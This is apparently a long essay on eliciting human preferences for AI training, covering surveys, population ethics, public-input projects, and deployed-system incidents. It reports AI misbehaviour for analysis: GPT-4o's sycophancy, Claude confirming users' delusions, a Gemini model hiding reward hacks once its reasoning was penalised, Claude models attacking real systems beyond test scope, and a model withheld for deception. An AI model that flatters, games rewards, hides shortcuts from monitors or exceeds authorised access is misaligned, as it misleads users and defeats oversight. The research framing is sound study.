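Surveys can probably avoid complete insensitivity to scale, as Carson argues, since not all of his 30 tests show it. But a reward for an AI system needs answers that rise by roughly the right amount as the stakes grow. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues disputed with Desvousges and others how to judge whether a rise is large enough. In one survey about chlorinated drinking water, people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk of death and $15.23 to remove a risk 600 times as large.

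Carson replies that each extra unit of a good is usually worth less than the last, and that people don't value ordinary purchases consistently either. In one experiment, students' valuations of coffee and pizza did not add up as simple economic theory requires. Diminishing value makes sense for pizza, and perhaps for birds if the survival of the species is what matters. It is harder to defend for deaths, because death is as bad for the thousandth person to die as for the first.

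The form of a question can affect answers more than the quantity it asks about. In a second experiment on oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues found that 3% of people named $1,000 or more when asked how much they would pay, but 34% said yes when asked whether they would pay exactly $1,000. The economist Jerry Hausman, quoted in an OECD review of the field, concluded that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", much like the raters who construct a preference when asked for one.

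### What comparisons would recover

Raters often give feedback by comparing options, so they see both quantities. Almost everyone would rather save 200,000 birds than 2,000. Kahneman and colleagues agree that people respond to quantity when they see it vary, but say people tend to add its effect to their other feelings instead of multiplying the two. In one of their studies, people rated the decline of various species. Ratings were higher for popular animals such as the dolphin, and a steep decline raised the rating by the same amount for every species.

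Comparisons therefore get the order right, but the size of the gap between scores depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of raters prefer saving 2,000 birds to saving 20, and 99% prefer saving 200,000 to saving 2,000. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both gaps as 4.6, so the three scores are 0, 4.6 and 9.2. An agent that maximises its average score would then be indifferent between saving 2,000 birds for certain and a coin toss between saving 20 and 200,000, although the coin toss saves about 100,000 birds on average. People may be that cautious about risk, but the raters weren't asked about gambles, and the scores reflect how obvious each choice was.

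A comparison can also reverse a judgement made in isolation. Kahneman and colleagues asked people how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to two causes. People who saw coral reefs first rated them 3.54, and people who saw a cancer of the elderly first rated it 2.84. When each cause came after the other, the cancer's rating rose to 4.18 and the reefs' rating fell to 3.24. Seen alone, the reefs seem important among ecological problems and the cancer seems minor among medical problems. People consider that human health matters more only when they compare the two. Many people would trust the comparative judgement in this case.

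### How many people should there be?

Population ethics is the philosophical study of decisions that affect how many people will ever live, such as whether to settle another planet. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments in which 5,776 people answered questions in population ethics.

They give the example of a world with 1 billion happy and 1.5 billion unhappy people. Forty years later it has 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy people, a gain of 2 billion happy lives and half a billion unhappy ones. The world has improved only if one unhappy life cancels out fewer than four happy ones. Any reward model used to judge such changes will contain an assumption about that number, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

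*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, reports that participants thought a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. For creating a new world, they wanted a ratio of about 100 to 1 on average. By that standard, a settlement with a million happy people and 20,000 unhappy ones should not be created, because its ratio is only 50 to 1. If happiness and suffering count equally, creating it would be very good. An average can also hide very different answers, so this one may describe the views of few participants.

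Participants also cared about both the total amount of happiness and the average, which can conflict. Suppose ten people live miserable lives, each with a happiness level of −10. Adding an eleventh person at −8 raises the average to about −9.8 but lowers the total from −100 to −108. Participants tended to prefer adding this person, even though the person would suffer and only the average would improve. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the better total grew stronger.

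Reflection probably corrected a mistake in this case. But caring only about total happiness implies that a vast enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone is perfectly happy. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Many people find it unacceptable, and philosophers still disagree about it after decades of debate. People can therefore move towards a principle after reflecting on one example and away from it after reflecting on another.

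Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Participants thought that creating a happy person was good, whereas many philosophers consider it neither good nor bad. They also thought that creating an unhappy person was bad. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that they showed little asymmetry between the two, which seems to contradict the extra weight they gave to suffering elsewhere. If adding a happy person is exactly as good as adding an unhappy one is bad, a population shouldn't need more happy people than unhappy ones to be neutral overall. Bruers praises the experiments but warns that framing effects are difficult to avoid in such surveys.

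An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears asked about a more ordinary case, a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that both a happy life and a life of suffering would be relevant to the decision, and only 15% thought that suffering alone was. But people have experience of families like this one and not of adding a billion people to a world, so it is unclear whether the same judgement should apply there.

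### Disagreement about AI answers

Some raters in the PRISM project scored near-identical exchanges inconsistently, and people also disagree with one another. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest part of the project, which recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants talked about anything they liked, about something important to them, and about something controversial in their community. At the start of each conversation, they saw up to four models' answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

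Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model on a scale of 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 with a standard deviation of about 15. They agreed much less about creativity, diversity and values. Value alignment averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26, and its scores roughly followed a bell curve, so about one person in six rated it below 28 and about one in six rated it above 80.

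Kirk and colleagues also found only weak correlations between these general opinions and what people said mattered once they had an answer in front of them. They suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. Someone might say in a survey that values don't matter, then care a great deal about them when a chatbot discusses euthanasia. A system trained on written principles could therefore behave differently from one trained on ratings, even if both learned from the same person.

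PRISM covers far more countries than most feedback data, but all the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. PRISM also instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room to explain a disputed question.

A larger survey suggests that ordinary feedback data understates disagreement. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If all the answers on offer express a similar outlook, raters with different outlooks can only choose the least bad one, so they appear to agree. To address this, the researchers generated answers that deliberately differed from one another and used them to collect almost 200,000 comparisons.

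### Whether discussion helps

A survey records what people think before they have heard anyone else's reasons. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that tries to find statements a group can accept. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner, which the members criticised and the system then revised.

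Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. The best statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. The main findings held up in a virtual assembly whose members were representative of the British population.

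Greater agreement doesn't necessarily bring a group closer to the truth. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may end up with a well-written statement of it. A group can also agree because the people who would object are missing. An assembly of men in 1850 might have deliberated carefully and agreed that women shouldn't vote. An assembly on the planetary constitution would likewise lack the people who would live under it.

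The *moral graph* is an attempt to find out which values people consider wiser, instead of which values they agree on. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. The chatbot asked what each person would pay attention to in that situation and summarised the answer as a value. Other participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. Each judgement that they had adds an arrow from the first value to the second, and the values that many arrows lead to become the target for training.

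About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often rose to the top, such as those of women who had themselves sought advice about an abortion, although nobody had labelled them as experts. This is the study's most promising result, because it suggests that people can recognise a wiser view than their own. But it depends on some participants having been through the situation, and nobody has lived a doubled lifespan. The arrows in the graph also record votes on which changes of mind count as progress, so participants make the value judgement about which route reflection should take.

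AI companies have tried simpler versions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting list overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic trained a model on each list and found that the one trained on the public's list was less biased on a standard test and about equally capable. But the public's list left out proposals that divided the participants, and those are where a developer most needs guidance. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights.

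In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with public input. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. In both companies' exercises, the public could influence the rules, but the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

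## What has been observed in deployed systems

Companies consult the public about their models only occasionally, but users can rate a chatbot's answers at any time, as they do in ChatGPT with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One advantage of these ratings over the rankings by InstructGPT's contractors is that they come from the people who asked the questions. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, and within days it had to withdraw the updated model.

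### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety, adherence to the company's Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced staff that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a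 day. OpenAI's initial account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time and concedes that a single default personality can't suit all of them.

OpenAI initially blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account on 2 May, it said that the update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

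Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.30 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.12. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, it released the update because the users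 liked it.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, it raises both the reward in training and the score in the test. The expert testers judged the model partly against the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, so they had a standard that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

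The episode fits the laboratory finding that people rate flattering chatbots more highly. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also saw that the chatbot's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

People were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier, and OpenAI admits that it hadn't focused on this use. Flattery does little damage when someone shares a birthday poem, but it is more serious when a nurse asks, after a bad shift, whether to resign.

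OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers and more weight on hands-on testing. These measures bring in judgements other than users' immediate approval, which seems right. In its initial account, OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help only where people eventually find out that an answer was bad, because users who don't realise that a chatbot's agreeable answers have misled them may still be very satisfied.

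### Ratings before and after people act

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether people do find out. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The study examined how often a conversation could leave people *situationally disempowered*, which it defines as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values.

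Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking jobs above wildlife. Or they might value the forest but, short of time, ask the chatbot to write their public comment and submit it even though it doesn't express their view.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For beliefs, a mild case is an AI failing to correct a wrong statistic, and a severe one is an AI confirming a delusion about a government plot. For values and actions, severity depends on how much the person hands over to the AI. This potential doesn't always lead to harm, since a doctor has the same kind of power over a patient and usually uses it well.

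One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This is a weak test, because a grader that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level of every human grade except severe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development.

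Usually the user proposed the false belief, the chatbot agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. In some conversations Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for the whole sample. They also looked for signs in the conversations that the harm had occurred, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

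| Kind of distortion | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The bottom row covers people who sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and came back unhappy. They made remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Later ratings can therefore correct earlier ones when people see the results and dislike them. But most people who had acted on a false belief still held it, and those conversations kept their high ratings.

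The low ratings are less surprising given that regret was often one of the signs used to place a conversation in that group. Sharma and colleagues also didn't follow up with users, so they missed people who regretted a message but never told Claude.

A more innocent explanation for the high ratings is that some people who ask for a finished message may want to delegate the task, and might still want to after thinking about it. For example, a widower who can't face answering forty letters of condolence isn't obviously betraying his values if Claude drafts the replies. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

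A model trained on human feedback may not simply reproduce users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The reward model was less biased towards disempowering answers than the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't protect users from them either.

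The share of moderate and severe cases in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could happen even if the number of such cases stayed the same. Suppose five of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about basic errors. If better models remove the complaints, five of the remaining 60 conversations are worrying, and the share rises from 5% to more than 8%. Sharma and colleagues found that the share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift between subjects can't fully explain the increase, but they couldn't identify the cause.

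### What people clicked and what they said they wanted

Social media companies were learning from users' behaviour long before chatbots became popular. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, including whether someone would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. It showed people the posts they seemed likely to engage with. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with posts in chronological order.

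Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets that the platform's algorithm chose for them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter regularly. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants judged all of these in random order, without being told which ones the algorithm had chosen.

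The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the recent tweets varied).

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, so engagement has some use as a measure of what they want. For political tweets, however, they preferred the ones it had not chosen. The algorithm also chose more tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and people felt worse about that side after reading them.

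The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry columnists will see a lot of anger under any ranking. Both sets of tweets reflect that choice, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, although the algorithm may have influenced which accounts people followed over the years. The survey also can't rule out that people said they didn't want angry politics because it was the respectable answer. If they did, their clicks would be better evidence of what they wanted.

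A natural remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", then keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed did, but about as much towards the other side.

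This suggests that impulsive clicks are not the only reason feedback fails. The participants considered each tweet and said what they wanted, and many apparently wanted to hear from people who agreed with them. Even if that is fine for each reader, it may be bad for a country in which everyone reads this way.

Milli and colleagues found a partial solution. Each tweet could receive one of only three scores, so many tied. If someone says yes to 14 tweets and the feed has room for ten, dropping the four most hostile fits their stated preferences as well as dropping any other four. Breaking ties this way greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The method adds a judgement about what is good for society, but uses it only to choose between tweets the person rated equally.

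The simulation used only about 20 tweets per person, around half of them chosen for engagement. A platform could search millions and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

It is less clear whether the algorithm has lasting effects on users. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that altered people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility. But if a whole platform rewards anger, users can learn to write angrier posts, and then even a chronological feed will be angrier. An experiment on a small share of users would miss this effect because it doesn't change what everyone else writes.

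### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something to check besides the answer. Training can spoil this evidence, as an error at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, often called a reward hack, is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints stored answers.

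*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on a small model that never became part of a product. The feedback came from an automatic penalty, not from users. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

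Suppose the model started with 100 hacks, about 11 silent and 89 openly discussed, and the total grew in line with those suspicious features. By the end there would be 126 hacks, about 46 silent and 80 openly discussed. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

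Google noticed because it could also examine the solutions. It compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which may have had other causes, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on.

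The same problem could arise with human raters. If they mark an answer down whenever its reasoning admits to a shortcut, training can reduce the admissions more easily than the shortcuts. The software agent in Lang and colleagues' example similarly gained by hiding its error messages. Dragan and Popa cite this risk as a reason Google doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

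### Security tests that reached real systems

Companies test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them practice targets on an isolated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had given them access.

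Believing such instructions partly excuses a model, but these models came across evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

In a practice network, a model that attacks only the computers it has permission to attack earns the same reward as one that attacks any computer it can reach. As with the CoinRun agent, the difference shows only in a new setting, in this case when the model encounters a real company's computer. Training could plausibly have contributed to the incidents in this way, but the incidents don't establish that it did.

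Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, along with *motivated reasoning* (finding arguments for a conclusion that suits the task) and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had also turned off the safeguards that limit such behaviour in its released models, as is normal in these tests. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

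A separate test helps to distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of concern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In an investigation published alongside that report, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce how frequently the model attacked, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

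If the model had simply mistaken real people for simulated ones, the correction should have helped. In this scenario, at least, the model could often give the right verdict without acting on it. Raters comparing its answers to questions about hacking would have found little to object to. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

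Nobody discovered the four earlier incidents through feedback on the models' work. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged by an automatic filter, and found nothing else as serious. People can't read 9.2 million transcripts, so this conclusion depends largely on an AI system's judgement of other AI systems.

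### Failures that people could recognise

Cases like these don't show how often deployed systems fail. A company has to explain itself when its model breaks into a stranger's computer, but it has no reason to publish anything when an agent reads an unexpected email about a faulty buckle and sensibly stops the shipments. Thousands of agents may do something like this every night without anyone reporting it. The sample of ordinary Claude conversations is more informative because it includes uneventful ones, and more than 99.9% of the conversations showed no severe potential for distorted beliefs. But that figure covers single conversations, and a slow change in what someone wants might not be visible in any of them.

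Better records alone wouldn't show what caused each failure. To find out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with all the other changes but without those ratings. Google had such a comparison for its penalty. Twitter would have to run the whole platform for a few years under another ranking, with the same users and news.

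Each of these problems also came to light because somebody could still recognise a bad result. OpenAI's staff could tell that an answer was fawning by reading it, and anyone who found the transcript of a break-in could see that it was wrong. The false beliefs that Sharma and colleagues describe were often extraordinary, for example that a dead person was alive and stalking the user. The users mostly went on believing them, but an outsider could see that they were false.

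An ordinary false belief would be much harder to spot. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her brother hasn't called since their father's funeral, and it confidently tells her that he resents her. She might believe this, give the answer a thumbs-up and stop calling him. If he was only ashamed of having missed the burial, neither she, a rater nor a model searching the transcripts could tell from the conversation that the chatbot was wrong.

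## Trials of methods meant to narrow the gap

The chatbot that told a woman her brother resented her could have admitted that it didn't know. Ordinary RLHF does little to encourage this, because the reward model gives every answer a definite score. One group of methods therefore tries to make a system treat its objective as uncertain. Other methods limit how hard a system pursues an objective that may be wrong, train it on reasons as well as examples, or help people judge its work.

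### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives into lava when it encounters it.

Under inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants on the terrain she had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they are designing for:

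P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that setting, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the stated one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot on Alice's map can either cross five squares of grass or take a detour with a time penalty of 1 point, and that β is 1. If each square of grass is worth −1, crossing is worth −5 and the detour −1, so there is a 98% chance that Alice would write a reward that produces the detour. If grass is harmless, crossing is worth 0, and the chance falls to 27%. Since Alice did write such a reward, the robot's estimate of the probability that grass is bad rises from an initial 50% to about 79%.

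The map contains no lava, so Alice would have written the same reward whether lava was worth −10 or 0. The probabilities the robot assigns to lava's possible values therefore don't change. Her formula may assign a number to lava, but that number isn't evidence of what lava is worth to her.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, it is worth 0 on average. Going around is worth −2, so a robot that maximises the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible. It then treats crossing as worth −10 and goes around.

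In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It still did well when it had no label for lava and used 50 raw sensor readings instead, provided that Alice's reward was fitted directly to those readings. Both robots did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target and Alice based her reward on those labels. The cautious robot then had the harder task of inferring both a suitable reward and its own uncertainty from behaviour planned on the sorted map. The literal robot did worse because the software was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The car-seat agent could make a similar mistake if it first sorted the email about the buckle into routine supplier mail.

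The robot's caution also keeps it away from good things that nobody mentioned, such as a giant pot of gold. In the example, going around the new terrain saves 8 points if it is lava, but loses 2 if it is harmless and 12 if it is gold.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are only relative. Suppose the car-seat agent thinks that shipping the suspect buckles is worth either −10 or 0, and that late delivery is worth −2. Compared with an ordinary night, shipping could score −10 and waiting scores −2, so the agent waits. Compared with the plan already under way, shipping scores 0 whatever the buckles are worth, while waiting scores either 8 or −2. Waiting now has the lower worst case, so the agent ships the seats. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Typical behaviour on the training map worked best, but they expect the right choice to depend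 on the situation.

The method still assumes that the robot's range of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. It also requires knowing which situations the designer had in mind. That is easy when Alice is working from a single map, but much harder when a language model has learned from thousands of comparisons by people who never wrote down what they were imagining. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), lets the robot ask the designer further questions, which should reduce unnecessary caution, but it too starts from usable prior beliefs about the true reward.

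### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on inverse reward design, has based a general proposal on this kind of uncertainty. As Quanta Magazine (2020) summarises it, a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. In an *assistance game*, the mathematical form of this idea, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant can therefore earn more reward by watching the person, asking questions and accepting corrections.

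Suppose the car-seat agent thinks a shipment has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 10% chance of being worth −40. Sending it without asking is worth 5 on average. If the agent asks, the owner will stop a bad shipment, which raises the average to 9. Subtracting 1 for waking the owner leaves 8, so the agent asks.

Critics object that this deference depends on what the agent believes. If the agent wrongly puts the chance of a bad shipment at 1%, it expects 9.5 from sending and only 8.9 from asking. If it has the right odds but thinks a sleepy owner gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, it expects only 4.1 from asking. In both cases the agent ships without asking, even though it is trying to serve the owner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't reveal how people go wrong, so the second mistake is hard to rule out.

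Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The player sees a transparent outline of the finished house, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

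A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the finished house and the player's next move, and used these predictions to plan. With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's actions from 200 to 158.

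The researchers then tested a version of it with real people, who each built the same house several times with different helpers. Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. They were impressed by how well the new assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

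Laidlaw and colleagues' results are good evidence that a system can learn what someone wants while working with them. The results don't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the researchers did not train an RLHF assistant for comparison. They thought raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step left or up.

The assistant also depended on a realistic model of human players. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players' moves badly, so the researchers used one that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Nobody has an equally good model of how people show what they want when the subject is pensions, grief or medical risk.

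Every player in the experiment also had a blueprint, so the assistant had to discover a goal that already existed. The test doesn't show what the assistant would do with someone who hadn't decided what to build.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version for chatbots in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still benefit from fooling the judge, whose verdict would be another proxy.

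In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a summary of the interview in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets having used the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable, and imagine a one-off process after which a system can run by itself. He also wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, which suggests that he doesn't expect better objectives to be enough.

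### Doing less with a doubtful objective

Developers can also leave the objective as it is and limit how far a system pursues it. The KL penalty used in RLHF does this by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The earlier illustrative best-of-n curve, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, can give an estimate of how much is lost by stopping too soon.

| Distance from the start | Answers per prompt | Gain in true reward |
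|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | about 12 | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.75 | about 3.5 million | 0.94 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

A developer who stops at half the best distance keeps three quarters of the gain and uses less than a hundredth of the computation. Stopping early loses little in this example because a good answer to an ordinary question is close to what the model would have written anyway.

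Caution gives up more benefit when the best option is far from anything familiar. Marklund and colleagues proved that some amount of limited optimisation helps under their assumptions. But the starting model would presumably almost never propose a cure for a cancer that no oncologist has been able to cure, so a strict KL limit would exclude that cure along with the disastrous options.

A *pessimistic* reward is more selective, because it reduces the score only where there is reason to doubt it. Researchers can build one by training several reward models on the same comparisons and using the lowest of their scores. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9, and a bizarre one 4.0, 0.2 and 3.1. The bizarre answer has the higher average, but the ordinary answer ranks higher under this method because its lowest score is 1.7, compared with 0.2 for the bizarre one.

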